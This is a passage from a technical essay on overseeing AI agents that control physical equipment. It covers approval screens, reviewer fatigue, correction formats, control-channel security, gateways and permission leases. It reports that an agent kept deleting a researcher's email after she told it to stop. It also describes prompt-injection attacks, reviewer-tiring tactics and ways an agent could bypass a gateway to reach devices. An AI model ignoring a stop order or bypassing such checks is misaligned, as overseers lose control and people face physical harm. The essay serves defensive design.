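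CISA's guidance uses an older scheme, the Purdue model, which numbers the levels of a plant from sensors and actuators at 0 to business networks at 4 and 5. Plants typically use predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, which may use data exported from the lower levels. The agencies prefer designs that send this data out without giving the AI system a persistent connection back in. An agent on the office network can then recommend a dose but has no path to the pump, even if an attacker controls the agent. This makes the agent less useful, since an operator has to carry out every recommendation.

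If the AI system fails, the agencies want the plant to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set the performance thresholds for switching in advance and be able to turn AI features off. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed for manual operation, and recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. A waterworks where an agent proposes every dose should therefore have its staff practise setting doses without it.

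### What makes an approval meaningful

An approval is only useful if the person can see what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious text leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent then requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

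A pump operator who can't see the recent doses has the same problem.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen to decide on 12 requests from a software agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
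| Exact command added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen may lead to fewer unsafe approvals than the plain log, but the study was too small to establish this. The adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

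Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A useful screen for the waterworks would show the pump, its current and proposed settings, the latest chlorine reading and recent doses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. These facts should come from the plant's own records, because an agent that has misunderstood its job will probably also describe it wrongly.

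The system must then carry out exactly what the person approved. Hossain and colleagues' gate ties each approval to the values the reviewer saw, and checks again if those values change. A plant could enforce this cryptographically, as with a signed mission, if the operator's device signed a record of the pump, the new setting, the expiry time and a single-use number. The record could also include conditions such as the chlorine reading, so the approval lapses if the reading moves too far. A signature doesn't protect an operator whose screen shows false information, so the display also belongs in the trusted base.

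Some actions are dangerous enough to need more than one approver. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend agreement among several agents when the stakes are moderate, and human approval as well when they are high. Agents that use the same model may share its mistakes, so a second person seems a better safeguard than another agent for the most dangerous actions. If two people each missed 24% of unsafe requests independently, both would miss about 6%. The benefit would be smaller if they read the same misleading screen, so the second approver should check a separate source, such as a gauge on the pump.

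### Why reviewers stop checking

People who see the same kind of prompt many times tend to approve it without reading it, which is called approval fatigue. The largest test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), involved the company's programming agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

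Anthropic published these results to support an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment. A plant operator would probably be more careful, although the decline over a session is worrying. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

Records of real use show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

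Reviewers did much better with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, rejecting about three-quarters of the unsafe requests. But half the requests in that study were unsafe, and reviewing them was the volunteers' only task. The Anthropic test, with one dangerous command among routine ones, is closer to an ordinary shift at a waterworks.

Setting rules in advance seems likely to reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money.

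The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions one at a time. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The result supports asking a person about each action when there are only 18, but it doesn't show that people would stay as careful through a whole shift.

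Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, is a different problem because it can mislead even someone who reads every prompt. An attacker could exploit both weaknesses. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their screen might state the wrong consequence and people might still trust it. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

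### Sixty actions an hour

Suppose an agent proposes 60 actions an hour and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each one. The reviews take 20 minutes of every hour. A proposal arrives about once a minute, so the person can't do much else that requires concentration. Three such agents would occupy one reviewer completely.

Giving people better information makes reviews take longer. At the 33.2 seconds volunteers typically spent on the best screen, 60 reviews take about 33 minutes, and a second agent would push the total past an hour.

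If 1% of the agent's 480 proposals in an eight-hour shift are dangerous, the reviewer has about five to catch. At the best screen's error rates, the reviewer would approve about one of them and reject 67 harmless proposals. At the detection rate in the Anthropic test, they would approve about four of the five. The true rates at a plant could be quite different, but the example shows that a reviewer might do a lot of work for limited protection. It would also be unfair to hold someone responsible for missing one dangerous proposal among 480.

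Approving plans instead of individual actions reduces the approver's workload. If the 60 actions belong to four deliveries, a person could spend two minutes on each delivery's plan and finish in eight minutes. People also seem to think harder about plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject plans because they prefer a different method, not because they are concerned about safety.

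Software can also handle the clear cases before a person reviews the rest. Hossain and colleagues' monitor traces how an agent produced each file and compares the result with the user's instructions. In 240 test runs with malicious material, agents carried out unsafe actions in 110 without the monitor's gate and in 13 with it, and the gate required no human review. With the gate, agents completed 206 of 240 harmless jobs, down from 214. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases where the monitor lacks the evidence to decide.

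### Correcting an agent while it works

A supervisor who watches an agent may need to correct it in the middle of a job. The usual method is to type another message, but the message may be ambiguous, and it can lose influence as the conversation grows. Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, propose giving corrections a fixed form that stays in the agent's instructions. There are three types:

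- A constraint reports a limit the agent doesn't know about, such as a robot's battery being too low for more work.
- A priority makes a job or type of job more urgent.
- A strategy gives general direction, such as keeping the robots in separate areas, for a set number of planning rounds or for the whole mission.

The supervisor fills in fields such as the robot's identity and how long the correction lasts. A server rejects incomplete entries before they reach the model. The software puts all current corrections at the start of every prompt. Constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. Only the supervisor's interface can add or remove a correction, so an agent that has read a malicious notice can't delete one.

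The researchers tested nine models on eight tasks with simulated robots, running each combination five times. In one task, where five robots had to move two heavy loads one after the other, a strategy correction raised the success rate of two models from 0 to 100% but lowered that of another from 100% to 0. Across the 71 usable comparisons, success rose in 18, fell in 13 and didn't change in 40. One model used up its output limit reasoning about the corrected task and never assigned the robots any work.

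The comparison runs had no correction, so the tests don't show whether the fixed form works better than an ordinary sentence, but they show that an accurate instruction can make a model's plan worse.

These corrections still work only if the model obeys them, because they reach it only as text in a prompt. The server protects the wording, but no separate program checks the model's plan against it. A "hard" constraint that robot 2 must take no more jobs therefore fails if the model gives robot 2 a job anyway. Yan describes a real case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email and didn't stop when she told it to.

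A designer could send the same correction to an authorization gate, which could easily reject every new job for robot 2. A preference for keeping robots spread out is harder to turn into a check, so it may be better left to the prompt.

The supervisor also has to notice the problem in time, and the Australian guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If a supervisor takes five seconds to notice a hazard, understand it and press stop, the warehouse robot from the earlier stopping calculation needs about 6.7 metres to halt safely instead of 0.95. Correcting the robot through the prompt would take even longer than using an emergency stop, because the correction has to wait for the next planning round.

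### Which actions can wait for a person

Individual approval best suits actions that are rare, hard to undo and slow enough to wait for a person's answer. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the Australian guidance as recommending human approval "where the cost of error is high". *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can apply this by always blocking some actions, automatically allowing low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. For physical devices, it also matters how quickly an action must happen and how often it occurs.

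| Type of action | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Emptying a chemical tank, restarting a machine after maintenance, turning off an alarm | Approval of each action, with a second person for the most dangerous |
| Making a delivery, inspecting a building, following a day's dosing schedule | Approval of the plan, and a new request for anything outside it |
| Small, frequent adjustments to a pump or heater | Automatic limits, with a person watching the trend |
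| Braking, balancing, moving joints | A local controller within physical limits |

The last group includes a prosthetic hand, whose wearer guides the movement continuously and can't stop to approve each finger position.

A system that needs approval for an action must be able to wait safely. If the operator doesn't reply, the system should take that as a refusal. A waterworks still has to treat its water in the meantime, so its conventional controller should keep the pump at a safe setting.

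An agent with automatic permission for small adjustments can make a large change through many small ones. Ten successive increases of 5% raise a dose by 63%. The limit on automatic adjustments should therefore apply to the total change since a person last approved the setting.

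## Securing the control channel and choosing where commands are checked

A hospital that signs every mission, caps its robot's speed and has a nurse approve each trip will still lose control of the robot if someone on the wireless network can send speed commands straight to the wheels. A model's refusal doesn't help if the command comes from another program, and the nurse's approval doesn't help if someone can change the destination afterwards. Of the safeguards described so far, only limits built into the hardware, such as a weak motor, work without a secure control channel.

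The methods for protecting messages are old and well tested. Designers disagree more about whether the final check of a command should happen in the manufacturer's cloud service, on a local gateway (a computer in the building that passes commands from the agent to the devices) or on the device itself.

### What each protection prevents

*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for writers of internet standards, lists replaying, inserting and deleting messages as separate attacks. Stopping one doesn't stop the others, so a control channel needs several protections.

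| Protection | What could happen to a delivery cart without it |
|---|---|
| Authentication | The cart obeys a stranger's laptop |
| Integrity | Someone changes 0.3 metres per second to 3 on the way |
| Encryption | Someone learns which patient is getting which medicine |
| Freshness | Someone records "go forward" and sends it again an hour later |
| Device identity | The gateway sends the cart's commands to an impostor |
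| Secure start-up | The cart starts altered software that ignores its speed limit |
| Remote attestation | The hospital keeps trusting a gateway that runs altered software |

The same calculation usually provides both authentication and integrity. The sender uses a secret key shared with the receiver to calculate a short authentication code from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. With a digital signature, the receiver stores only the public key, which a thief can't use to forge commands. A shared key takes less computation but is riskier to store, because someone who opens a cart and reads its memory can forge commands to that cart, or to every cart if the hospital gave them all the same key. Each device should therefore have its own key, and the owner needs a way to replace it.

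Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from copying a command and sending it again later, because the attacker doesn't need to read it. RCAN, a small project that is writing a protocol for robots, explains in *Replay Attack Prevention* that a captured signed command stays valid forever unless the robot checks its age. RCAN requires the robot to reject messages with old timestamps and keep a list of the message numbers it has seen recently. The list catches copies that arrive before their timestamps are too old. If the robot accepts only messages less than five seconds old, it has to remember only five seconds of numbers. A device without a reliable clock can instead send the gateway a random number and accept only a command that includes it.

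In a secure start-up, code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first program before running it. Each program then checks the next, so altered software can't run after a restart. Remote attestation lets another computer confirm the result. That computer sends a random number, and a security chip signs it together with a record of the software that started. *HACP* (Sun, 2026), an internet draft for connecting agents to small computers that control hardware, suggests using attestation for the gateway program, its operating system and the device's identity. The draft leaves the details to a later version, and it expired in November 2026. Attestation can establish which software is running, but not whether that software has a mistake in it.

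Protocols usually leave some of the security work to the operator. The *Threat Model* for Zenoh, a communication protocol that some robots use, excludes key distribution, attacks on the device itself and misuse of a message's contents. A hospital could follow such a protocol exactly and still give a key to the wrong person.

### A login for one vacuum that opened thousands

An attacker with a valid login doesn't have to forge anything. In February 2026, news outlets reported that a software engineer had used an AI coding assistant to help write an app to drive his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, DJI's servers accepted the app's login and then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras and listen through their microphones. Sims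 reports in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* that the engineer could also steer the vacuums, and that the same servers handled several thousand portable power stations.

*DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (Business Standard, 2026), a summary of The Verge's reporting, explains that the servers didn't properly limit what a user could reach after logging in. The encryption had not failed. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the engineer's token as meant to prove that he owned a specific device. The servers established only that he was a customer, but they needed to check the user, the device and the requested function together on every command.

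DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company's own review found the problem in late January and that the company saw no evidence of misuse. It also lists three security certifications for the vacuum, including one to ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer products. Evidently, a buyer can't treat such certificates as proof that a product's servers check who owns each device.

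The case is evidence both for and against checking commands in the cloud. One mistake exposed every vacuum at once, but DJI also fixed it for every owner with two server updates, on 8 and 10 February, that required no action from owners. If the mistake had been in the vacuums' own software, each vacuum would have needed an update.

DJI has since made one model less dependent on its servers. Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*, reports that a Local Data Mode stores and processes the Romo 2's data on the robot, which can still navigate and avoid obstacles offline. In this mode, a flaw in the cloud service should expose much less, but a device in the home must still check who is allowed to command the vacuum.

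### Permissions that the receiver checks

Robot software can make that decision at the receiving end. ROS 2 is a widely used open-source framework in which programs exchange messages under named topics. A camera program might publish images on one topic while the wheel controller listens for speeds on another. Without security, any program that can reach the robot's network can publish a speed.

Secure ROS 2 gives a program a private key and a certificate signed by an authority that the robot's owner controls. A second signed file lists the topics the program may publish to or listen to. When two programs connect, each checks the other's certificate and permissions, so the check doesn't depend on a central server.

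With these permissions, the owner can let the agent's program publish destinations but reserve speeds for the navigation software. An attacker who took over the agent could then send the robot to the wrong room but couldn't drive its wheels directly. Like an ordinary access token, though, the permissions don't cover what a message contains, so the robot still needs an authorization gate and a speed limit. The owner also has to turn on ROS 2's security, which is off by default.

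Matter, a standard for smart-home products, puts an access list on each device. Each entry names a controller, such as a phone or a home hub, and states which functions it may use and at what level, from viewing a setting to administering the device. A door lock could let the hub turn the bolt but let only the owner's phone change the list. If an attacker took over the hub and tried to add another controller, the lock would reject the request.

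The list can't stop an attacker who wants something the hub is allowed to do. If a householder and an AI agent both use the lock through the same hub, the lock receives the same kind of command from the same controller and can't detect that a stranger's email prompted one of them. Only the hub, or another program closer to the agent, has that information. Checking on the device therefore protects much better against unauthorized controllers than against an authorized controller relaying a command that an attacker prompted.

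### A gateway for very small devices

Access lists and certificates take memory, and many devices have little. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, May 2026) proposes a protocol for microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside lamps, sensors and simple motors. Some have only 32 to 64 kilobytes of program storage, while a minimal MCP server takes about 80 to 120 kilobytes. The protocol therefore puts the checks on the gateway, which becomes the only trust boundary. By default, the device carries out any command it receives.

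A file called a manifest describes each command the device accepts. For a lamp, it might say that "set brightness" takes a number in percent between 0 and 100 and requires the permission "lamp.write". The gateway presents this to the model as an ordinary MCP tool. When the model calls the tool, the gateway checks that:

- the session's token is genuine and hasn't expired
- the command and all its parameters appear in the manifest
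- the token includes the required permission
- each value has the right type and lies within its range

Declaring units is meant to prevent a common mistake, in which a model asked to raise the temperature to 72 sends 72 to a heater that takes degrees Celsius. If the model does this despite the declared unit, a range of 5 to 30 would make the gateway reject the number. But a value in the wrong unit can still fall within the allowed range. If the model sends the lamp 0.5, meaning half, the gateway will accept it as 0.5 percent.

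The protocol also supports trial runs, in which the gateway marks a command so that the device predicts the result without acting. Yang recommends this before irreversible actions such as unlocking a door. The prediction is only as good as the device maker's code for it, and the state of the door can change between the trial and the real command.

Yang tested the checks on a smart lamp with three commands: set the brightness, set a text label and reboot. Five models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax received 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and produced 675 usable calls. The prompts covered six kinds of error or attack.

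| Type of call | Rejected by the gateway | Rejected under plain MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot without permission | 138 of 138 | 0 of 138 |
| Injected instructions | 125 of 160 (78%) | 2 of 160 (1%) |

The gateway rejected every reboot because it checks permissions on every call and the session had no permission to reboot. This confirms that the check works but gives little evidence about how hard it is to defeat. Plain MCP let the reboots through because Yang tested only its tool descriptions. A server using MCP's optional authorization could also have required a scope for rebooting.

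The injection result is more informative. In 153 of the 160 cases, the model copied the malicious text into the lamp's label instead of following it. Limits on the label's length and characters caught 118 of these and missed 35. A label can't hurt anyone directly, but it could mislead another agent that reads it later. Yang had added those limits after the protocol stopped only 30% of injections in an earlier run of 295 calls. The 78% therefore comes partly from a defence adjusted to this kind of attack, and new attacks might succeed more often.

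The gateway rejected only 11% of calls in tests meant to provoke out-of-range values and 6% in tests meant to provoke confused units. Most of the calls were already legal when they reached the gateway. For example, a model told to set the brightness to 200 usually sent 100.

Checks against a well-written description in OpenAPI, a common format for specifying web services, rejected the same share of calls in every category as the protocol's checks did. Yang regards the tie as a success because a web server is far too large for a microcontroller, while this protocol adds only 27.6 kilobytes of program and 0.6 kilobytes of working memory to the device. But the checks in the test ran on the gateway, an ordinary computer with ample memory and storage, so a designer could check calls against an OpenAPI description there and still send the lamp a short message. The test is therefore stronger evidence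 for strict descriptions of commands than for this protocol.

### One command and its counter

Setting the lamp to 50% takes 19 bytes, compared with about 180 for the same call in MCP's text format.

| Part of the message | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Protocol version | 1 |
| Kind of message, such as command or trial run | 1 |
| Message number | 2 |
| Code for the command's name | 2 |
| Values | 13 |
| **Total without authentication** | **19** |
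| Authentication code (optional) | 16 |
| **Total with authentication** | **35** |

A trial run and a real command differ by a single bit. Without the optional authentication code, an attacker who can alter messages on a shared cable could flip that bit and turn a harmless test into an action. The code would make the altered message fail the device's check.

The authentication code adds little delay. The test boards used a serial link at 115,200 bits per second, according to Device Context Protocol's *DCP* (2026), the project's software page. Such a link normally uses ten bits to send a byte, so 16 more bytes add about 1.4 milliseconds. Yang measured a median round trip of 15.6 milliseconds for a command and its reply. A simpler format without any checks took practically the same time on the same board, because the serial link and the host computer accounted for nearly all the delay. The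 features listed for the 15.6-millisecond measurement include permissions and ranges but not the authentication code.

The two-byte message number has 65,536 possible values. At 100 commands a second, it repeats after

65,536 / 100 ≈ 655 seconds

or about 11 minutes. A sender that waited 15.6 milliseconds for each reply could manage only 64 commands a second, and would take about 17 minutes.

A device that used this number to reject replays couldn't simply require a higher number each time, because the count returns to 0 after 65,535. A common rule treats a number as new if it lies in the next half of the range, but a recorded message would then look new again after about five and a half minutes. A four-byte number would last about 497 days at the same rate and add only two bytes. Replacing the key before the numbers run out would also work. Either way, the device must keep the last number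 it accepted through a power cut or agree on a new key when it restarts.

The Device Context Protocol specification, version 0.3, lets the sender choose the number and has the device copy it into the reply, which helps the sender match replies to commands. It doesn't require the device to reject a number it has seen before, and messages carry no timestamp. An attacker who has recorded a signed command therefore doesn't need to wait 11 minutes and can replay it at any time until the owner changes the key. Repeating "brightness 50%" does no harm, but repeating "open the valve by another 10%" could.

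Encrypting the link is part of the defense against replay. Device Context Protocol's *Security policy* recommends it for shared cables and public message servers, and common encryption methods such as TLS have their own replay protection. The policy also suggests token lifetimes of minutes where possible, instead of the default hour. A short lifetime doesn't stop the replay described here, because the gateway checks the token and the device never receives it.

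The authentication code also covers only the last stage, from gateway to device. Between the agent and the gateway, the protocol relies on whatever security the MCP software provides. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a separate internet draft, proposes signatures and replay protection for each MCP message. An operator needs to secure both stages, because the gateway will add a valid authentication code to a forged request that arrives with a valid token.

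### Closing every other path to the actuator

The DJI engineer wrote his own app, so no check built into DJI's app could have stopped him. Similarly, if an agent, or someone else, can send messages straight to the device, they can bypass a check in the agent's software.

Bypassing the gateway is a particular problem with agents that write and run programs. Suppose the agent and the gateway program run on the same computer, which is connected to the lamp by a serial cable. If the agent can open the serial port, it can send any command directly to the lamp, and a lamp that accepts every message will obey. The authentication code prevents this only if the agent can't read the key. The protocol's security policy recommends keeping keys in the operating system's protected store rather than in ordinary files, where a coding agent may find them. The manifest needs protection too, like any other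 safety setting.

*ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system in which the agent chooses from 44 registered tools, and a host program outside the agent checks every command that would change the physical world before sending it on. The agent can't call a controller that the host hasn't registered or rewrite a tool's definition, and it never handles commands for individual joints. It may also run some code of its own, so these limits have to hold against that code as well as against a badly chosen tool.

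Under Sun's draft, the gateway fixes its list of tools at startup, and the default set may not include a general command line. Each tool has a risk level from 0 to 3. By default, sessions may use tools up to level 2, which includes physical movement, but the operator can raise this limit. If any step in a multi-step job fails validation, the gateway rejects the whole job before running any step. According to the draft, none of these measures helps against someone who can change the gateway's settings.

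A hospital cart may have other control paths that don't involve the agent, such as a service port, a Bluetooth connection for setup, a remote-support login and a manufacturer's app. Each can move the wheels, and each may have its own password that nobody has changed since delivery. The hospital should list all these paths, remove those it doesn't need and route the rest through the same check. To find any path that bypasses the gateway, the hospital can disconnect the gateway and try to move the cart by every other means.

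The emergency stop is an exception and should work without a login, a gateway or a network, since pressing it can only take power away from the agent. Staff may also need a way to push a stalled cart out of a doorway by hand.

### When commands stop arriving

A secure channel can still fall silent. Cables break, programs crash, and an attacker who can't forge a message may be able to jam it. A cart that keeps carrying out its last command will travel

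0.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 5 cm

during 100 milliseconds of silence. After a second it will have gone 50 centimetres, still without braking. The device itself needs a timer that ends the movement, because no other part of the system can reach the motor once the link is down.

Safety protocols for factory networks address this problem by having both ends check for messages that the network has lost, delayed, repeated, reordered or damaged. Each message carries a running number that reveals gaps and repeats. Identifiers reveal a message sent to the wrong machine, a checksum reveals damage, and a timer reveals delay. An emergency-stop button on such a network repeatedly sends a signal that it has not been pressed. The machine stops if the button is pressed or the signal stops arriving, so cutting the cable also stops the machine.

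A program can freeze in a way that keeps sending its last message. A timer that resets only when the running number advances will stop the cart in that case, whereas one that resets on any message would let it keep driving. These measures are meant for accidents. An attacker can calculate a checksum or choose the next number, so a factory that expects attacks also needs cryptographic authentication.

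The timeout length is a compromise. Suppose a cart is sent a command every 20 milliseconds and the network loses 1% of commands at random.

| The cart stops after missing | Distance at 0.5 m/s | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 commands in a row (40 ms) | 2 cm | About 3 minutes |
| 3 commands in a row (60 ms) | 3 cm | About 6 hours |
| 5 commands in a row (100 ms) | 5 cm | About 6 years |

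Real wireless networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false stops would be more frequent than this. The pattern still suggests that a few extra centimetres can greatly improve reliability, and that designers should measure losses in the actual building before they choose.

The local controller has to send these regular commands because a language model is too slow. The timer then detects a failure between the controller and the motor, but not a failure of the agent. Detecting that requires a separate, longer timeout, perhaps tied to the current goal. Sun's draft closes a session after 300 seconds without activity by default, and its example of a tool that switches an electrical output has a time limit of one second. A machine moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 150 metres in 300 seconds and 50 centimetres in one second. These limits are reasonable for closing unused sessions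 and ending slow calls, but a moving machine needs a much shorter timeout.

The Device Context Protocol specification doesn't define what a device should do when commands stop. This hardly matters for a lamp, but it does for wheels. A designer could make each drive command expire, because the manifest can include a duration with an upper limit. If "drive at 0.5 metres per second" may last at most 200 milliseconds, the device travels no more than 10 centimetres after the last command before the motor starts to stop, whatever happens to the gateway.

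### Cloud, gateway or device

Each location for the final check fails in its own way.

| Final check | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | The manufacturer can correct a mistake for every device at once | The same mistake can expose every device, and the check needs an internet connection |
| Local gateway | It has room for missions and detailed rules, and it works offline | Anyone who takes it over or gets round it can command the devices behind it |
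| Device | It can refuse a command from a compromised gateway | It has less memory, may miss updates and lacks information about the wider job |

Yang says that relying on the gateway trades "defense-in-depth for tractability on cheap silicon". The measurements weaken that argument a little, because the 27.6 kilobytes on the device already include the code that verifies authentication codes, and comparing a number with a maximum adds very little. The specification also lets designers enforce ranges and permissions on the gateway, the device or both. For a device with a motor, a few fixed limits on the chip seem well worth the space.

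Permissions that change with each job are harder to keep on a small device. It would need a reliable clock, a way to receive new missions and enough computing power to verify an operator's signature. With all three, it could check the signed mission itself, so a compromised gateway couldn't forge one. A delivery robot has a computer that can do this easily, but a lamp lacks the necessary hardware and would gain little from the check.

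The DJI mistake can also happen with tokens inside a building. A token in the Device Context Protocol lists permissions, an expiry time and a session, but has no field for the device. If one gateway controlled all the lamps in a hospital and every lamp used the permission "lamp.write", a token issued for one lamp would work on all of them. The operator can avoid this by putting the lamp's name in the permission, but the protocol doesn't require it. If the operator forgot to do the same for door locks, a separate key or access list on each lock would limit the damage.

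For most machines that move, it makes sense to divide the work among the device, its gateway and the cloud. The device should authenticate the gateway, reject repeated messages, enforce fixed physical limits and stop when commands cease, since these rules rarely change. The gateway can check each action against the mission. The cloud can distribute updates and identities without having final authority over any movement.

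No published comparison shows how much security the extra check on the device adds. Yang's test scored each call at the gateway, before anything was sent to a device, so it can't measure this. A useful trial would run the same agent, with the same tasks and permissions, on three versions of the same machine, each with the final check in a different place, and count unauthorized movements at the motor. If the gateway was uncompromised and nobody could bypass it, checks on the gateway and on the device should block the same commands. The difference would appear when researchers took over the gateway, stole its key, replayed a command or connected to the device directly. For each of these attacks, about 300 independent trials without an unauthorized movement would put the true rate of such movements below 1% with 95% confidence.

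The trial should also measure the drawbacks of the extra check. Researchers could count the ordinary jobs that each version wrongly blocks, then plant a mistake in the permissions and measure how long it takes to correct on every device.

Even good results would not show how often gateways fail in real buildings compared with how often devices run outdated permissions. Manufacturers and operators would have to supply those figures from their own records. If gateway break-ins proved rare and outdated permissions common, checking commands only at the gateway would be better for a lamp. A lock or a motor would justify its own check even if break-ins were much rarer, because one wrong command could let an intruder in or injure someone.

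## Withdrawing permission while the device is moving

A site manager can close a dumping area while an excavator is already swinging a tonne of soil towards it. Even if every earlier check was correct, whether it ran in the cloud, on a gateway or on the machine, the soil will land in the closed area unless something interrupts the movement. Designers disagree about whether checking a command once, before the machine starts, is enough, and about whether a machine that loses its permission should simply stop.

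Checking permission once, before a movement starts, takes little computation and adds no delay during the movement. This is enough for a lamp, which reaches its new brightness before anyone could withdraw permission. A machine at rest usually does less damage than a moving one, but stopping partway through a movement can also cause harm. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's proposal for governing autonomous robots, describes a robot that loses its authorization while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If it stops halfway, it may cause the kind of injury that the authorization rules exist to prevent. The proposal therefore treats withdrawing authority and physically stopping as separate decisions.

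### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call the first problem "time of check to time of use". *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes it in cloud computing, where one program approves an agent's change to a server and another carries it out later. In between, someone may have changed the server's access rules or shut it down, so that a genuine approval is based on conditions that no longer hold. A second check immediately before the change closes most of the gap, because the change itself is usually quick.

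The delivery robot takes 83 seconds to drive down its 100-metre corridor. If a gate approves "drive to Station 101" as a single action and the operator cancels the mission after 10 seconds, the robot may keep driving for another 73 seconds. A short expiry time on the mission token helps only if something checks the token during the drive.

One remedy is to pause a long movement just before an irreversible step. The software in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the task and each action in advance, then pauses a robot arm whenever the arm is about to open its gripper or pour something. A fast decision model uses the current camera images to score whether that step is still safe. In one test scene, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell to put in it, so a check made before the lift would have found the basket empty.

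With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner, the share of simulated runs that caused or risked harm fell from 11.2% to zero. The checks added about 4 seconds to an average run of 245 seconds. On a real arm, Astra caused or risked harm in 2 of 13 tasks without the checks and in none with them, although none in 13 would be compatible with a true rate of 20%. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the pause separately from the rest of their software, so its own contribution is unknown. During the pause, the software checks only whether a step is safe, but a designer could also have it check at that point whether the operator still permits the step.

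Queued commands need a different remedy. After an operator withdraws permission, the robot's software may still hold a destination that the model sent a moment earlier. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes a navigation system that gives each permission a version number and attaches it to every command. The number goes up whenever the operator revokes or replaces the permission, so the robot ignores old commands even after receiving a new permission.

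A robot can't act on a message withdrawing permission if the message never arrives. *Physical AI* (2026) describes leases, permissions that expire at a deadline on the device's own clock unless supervising software renews them. New commands from the model don't renew a lease, so if the supervisor crashes, the agent loses its authority at the deadline even if it keeps sending commands. A timer that only detects when commands stop arriving would not catch the crash in that case.

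A lease has to end early enough for the device to stop in time. If the device has to reach a safe state within 2 seconds of the last lease renewal and needs 0.8 seconds to get there, the lease can last at most 1.2 seconds.

### Tying permission to one exact motion

Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, combine a lease with a second check at the start and continuous checks during the movement. They designed the system for a 30-tonne excavator that takes its instructions from a language model, and tested it in simulation. One job goes through these stages:

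1. The operator issues a mission, which here includes the permitted dumping areas, and a permission that the operator can revoke.
2. The model proposes a skill, a destination, a target and a speed.
3. A trusted program outside the model turns the proposal into an exact motion, which specifies the angles of the cab, boom, arm and bucket at each moment.
4. Another program checks points along that motion against the limits of the joints, hydraulic cylinders and oil flow.
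5. The gateway issues a single-use lease. An authentication code ties it to the action, the exact motion, the machine's starting state and the current version of the mission.
6. Just before the machine moves, the gateway checks all of this again. If everything matches, it uses up the lease and starts the motion.
7. While the machine moves, a supervisor checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission is still valid, that the mission hasn't changed and that the joints are close to their planned positions. If any of these checks fails, it requests a stop.

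The lease covers the exact motion because a description such as "dump the load" fits many motions. An attacker could replace the approved motion with one that passes a check of the mission's general limits but ends at a different pad. The replacement's hash wouldn't match the one in the lease.

The gateway also locks the permission record during the initial check. Without the lock, the operator could close the site after the gateway reads the record but before the machine starts to move.

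A heavy machine never holds perfectly still, so the gateway has to accept small differences from the starting position in the lease. It allows the motion if every joint is within a tolerance ρ of that position. To find ρ, the software takes the smallest room that the motion leaves before any joint or cylinder reaches its limit, expressed as an angle, and subtracts a reserve:

ρ = smallest remaining room − (fastest joint speed × time between checked points) / 2

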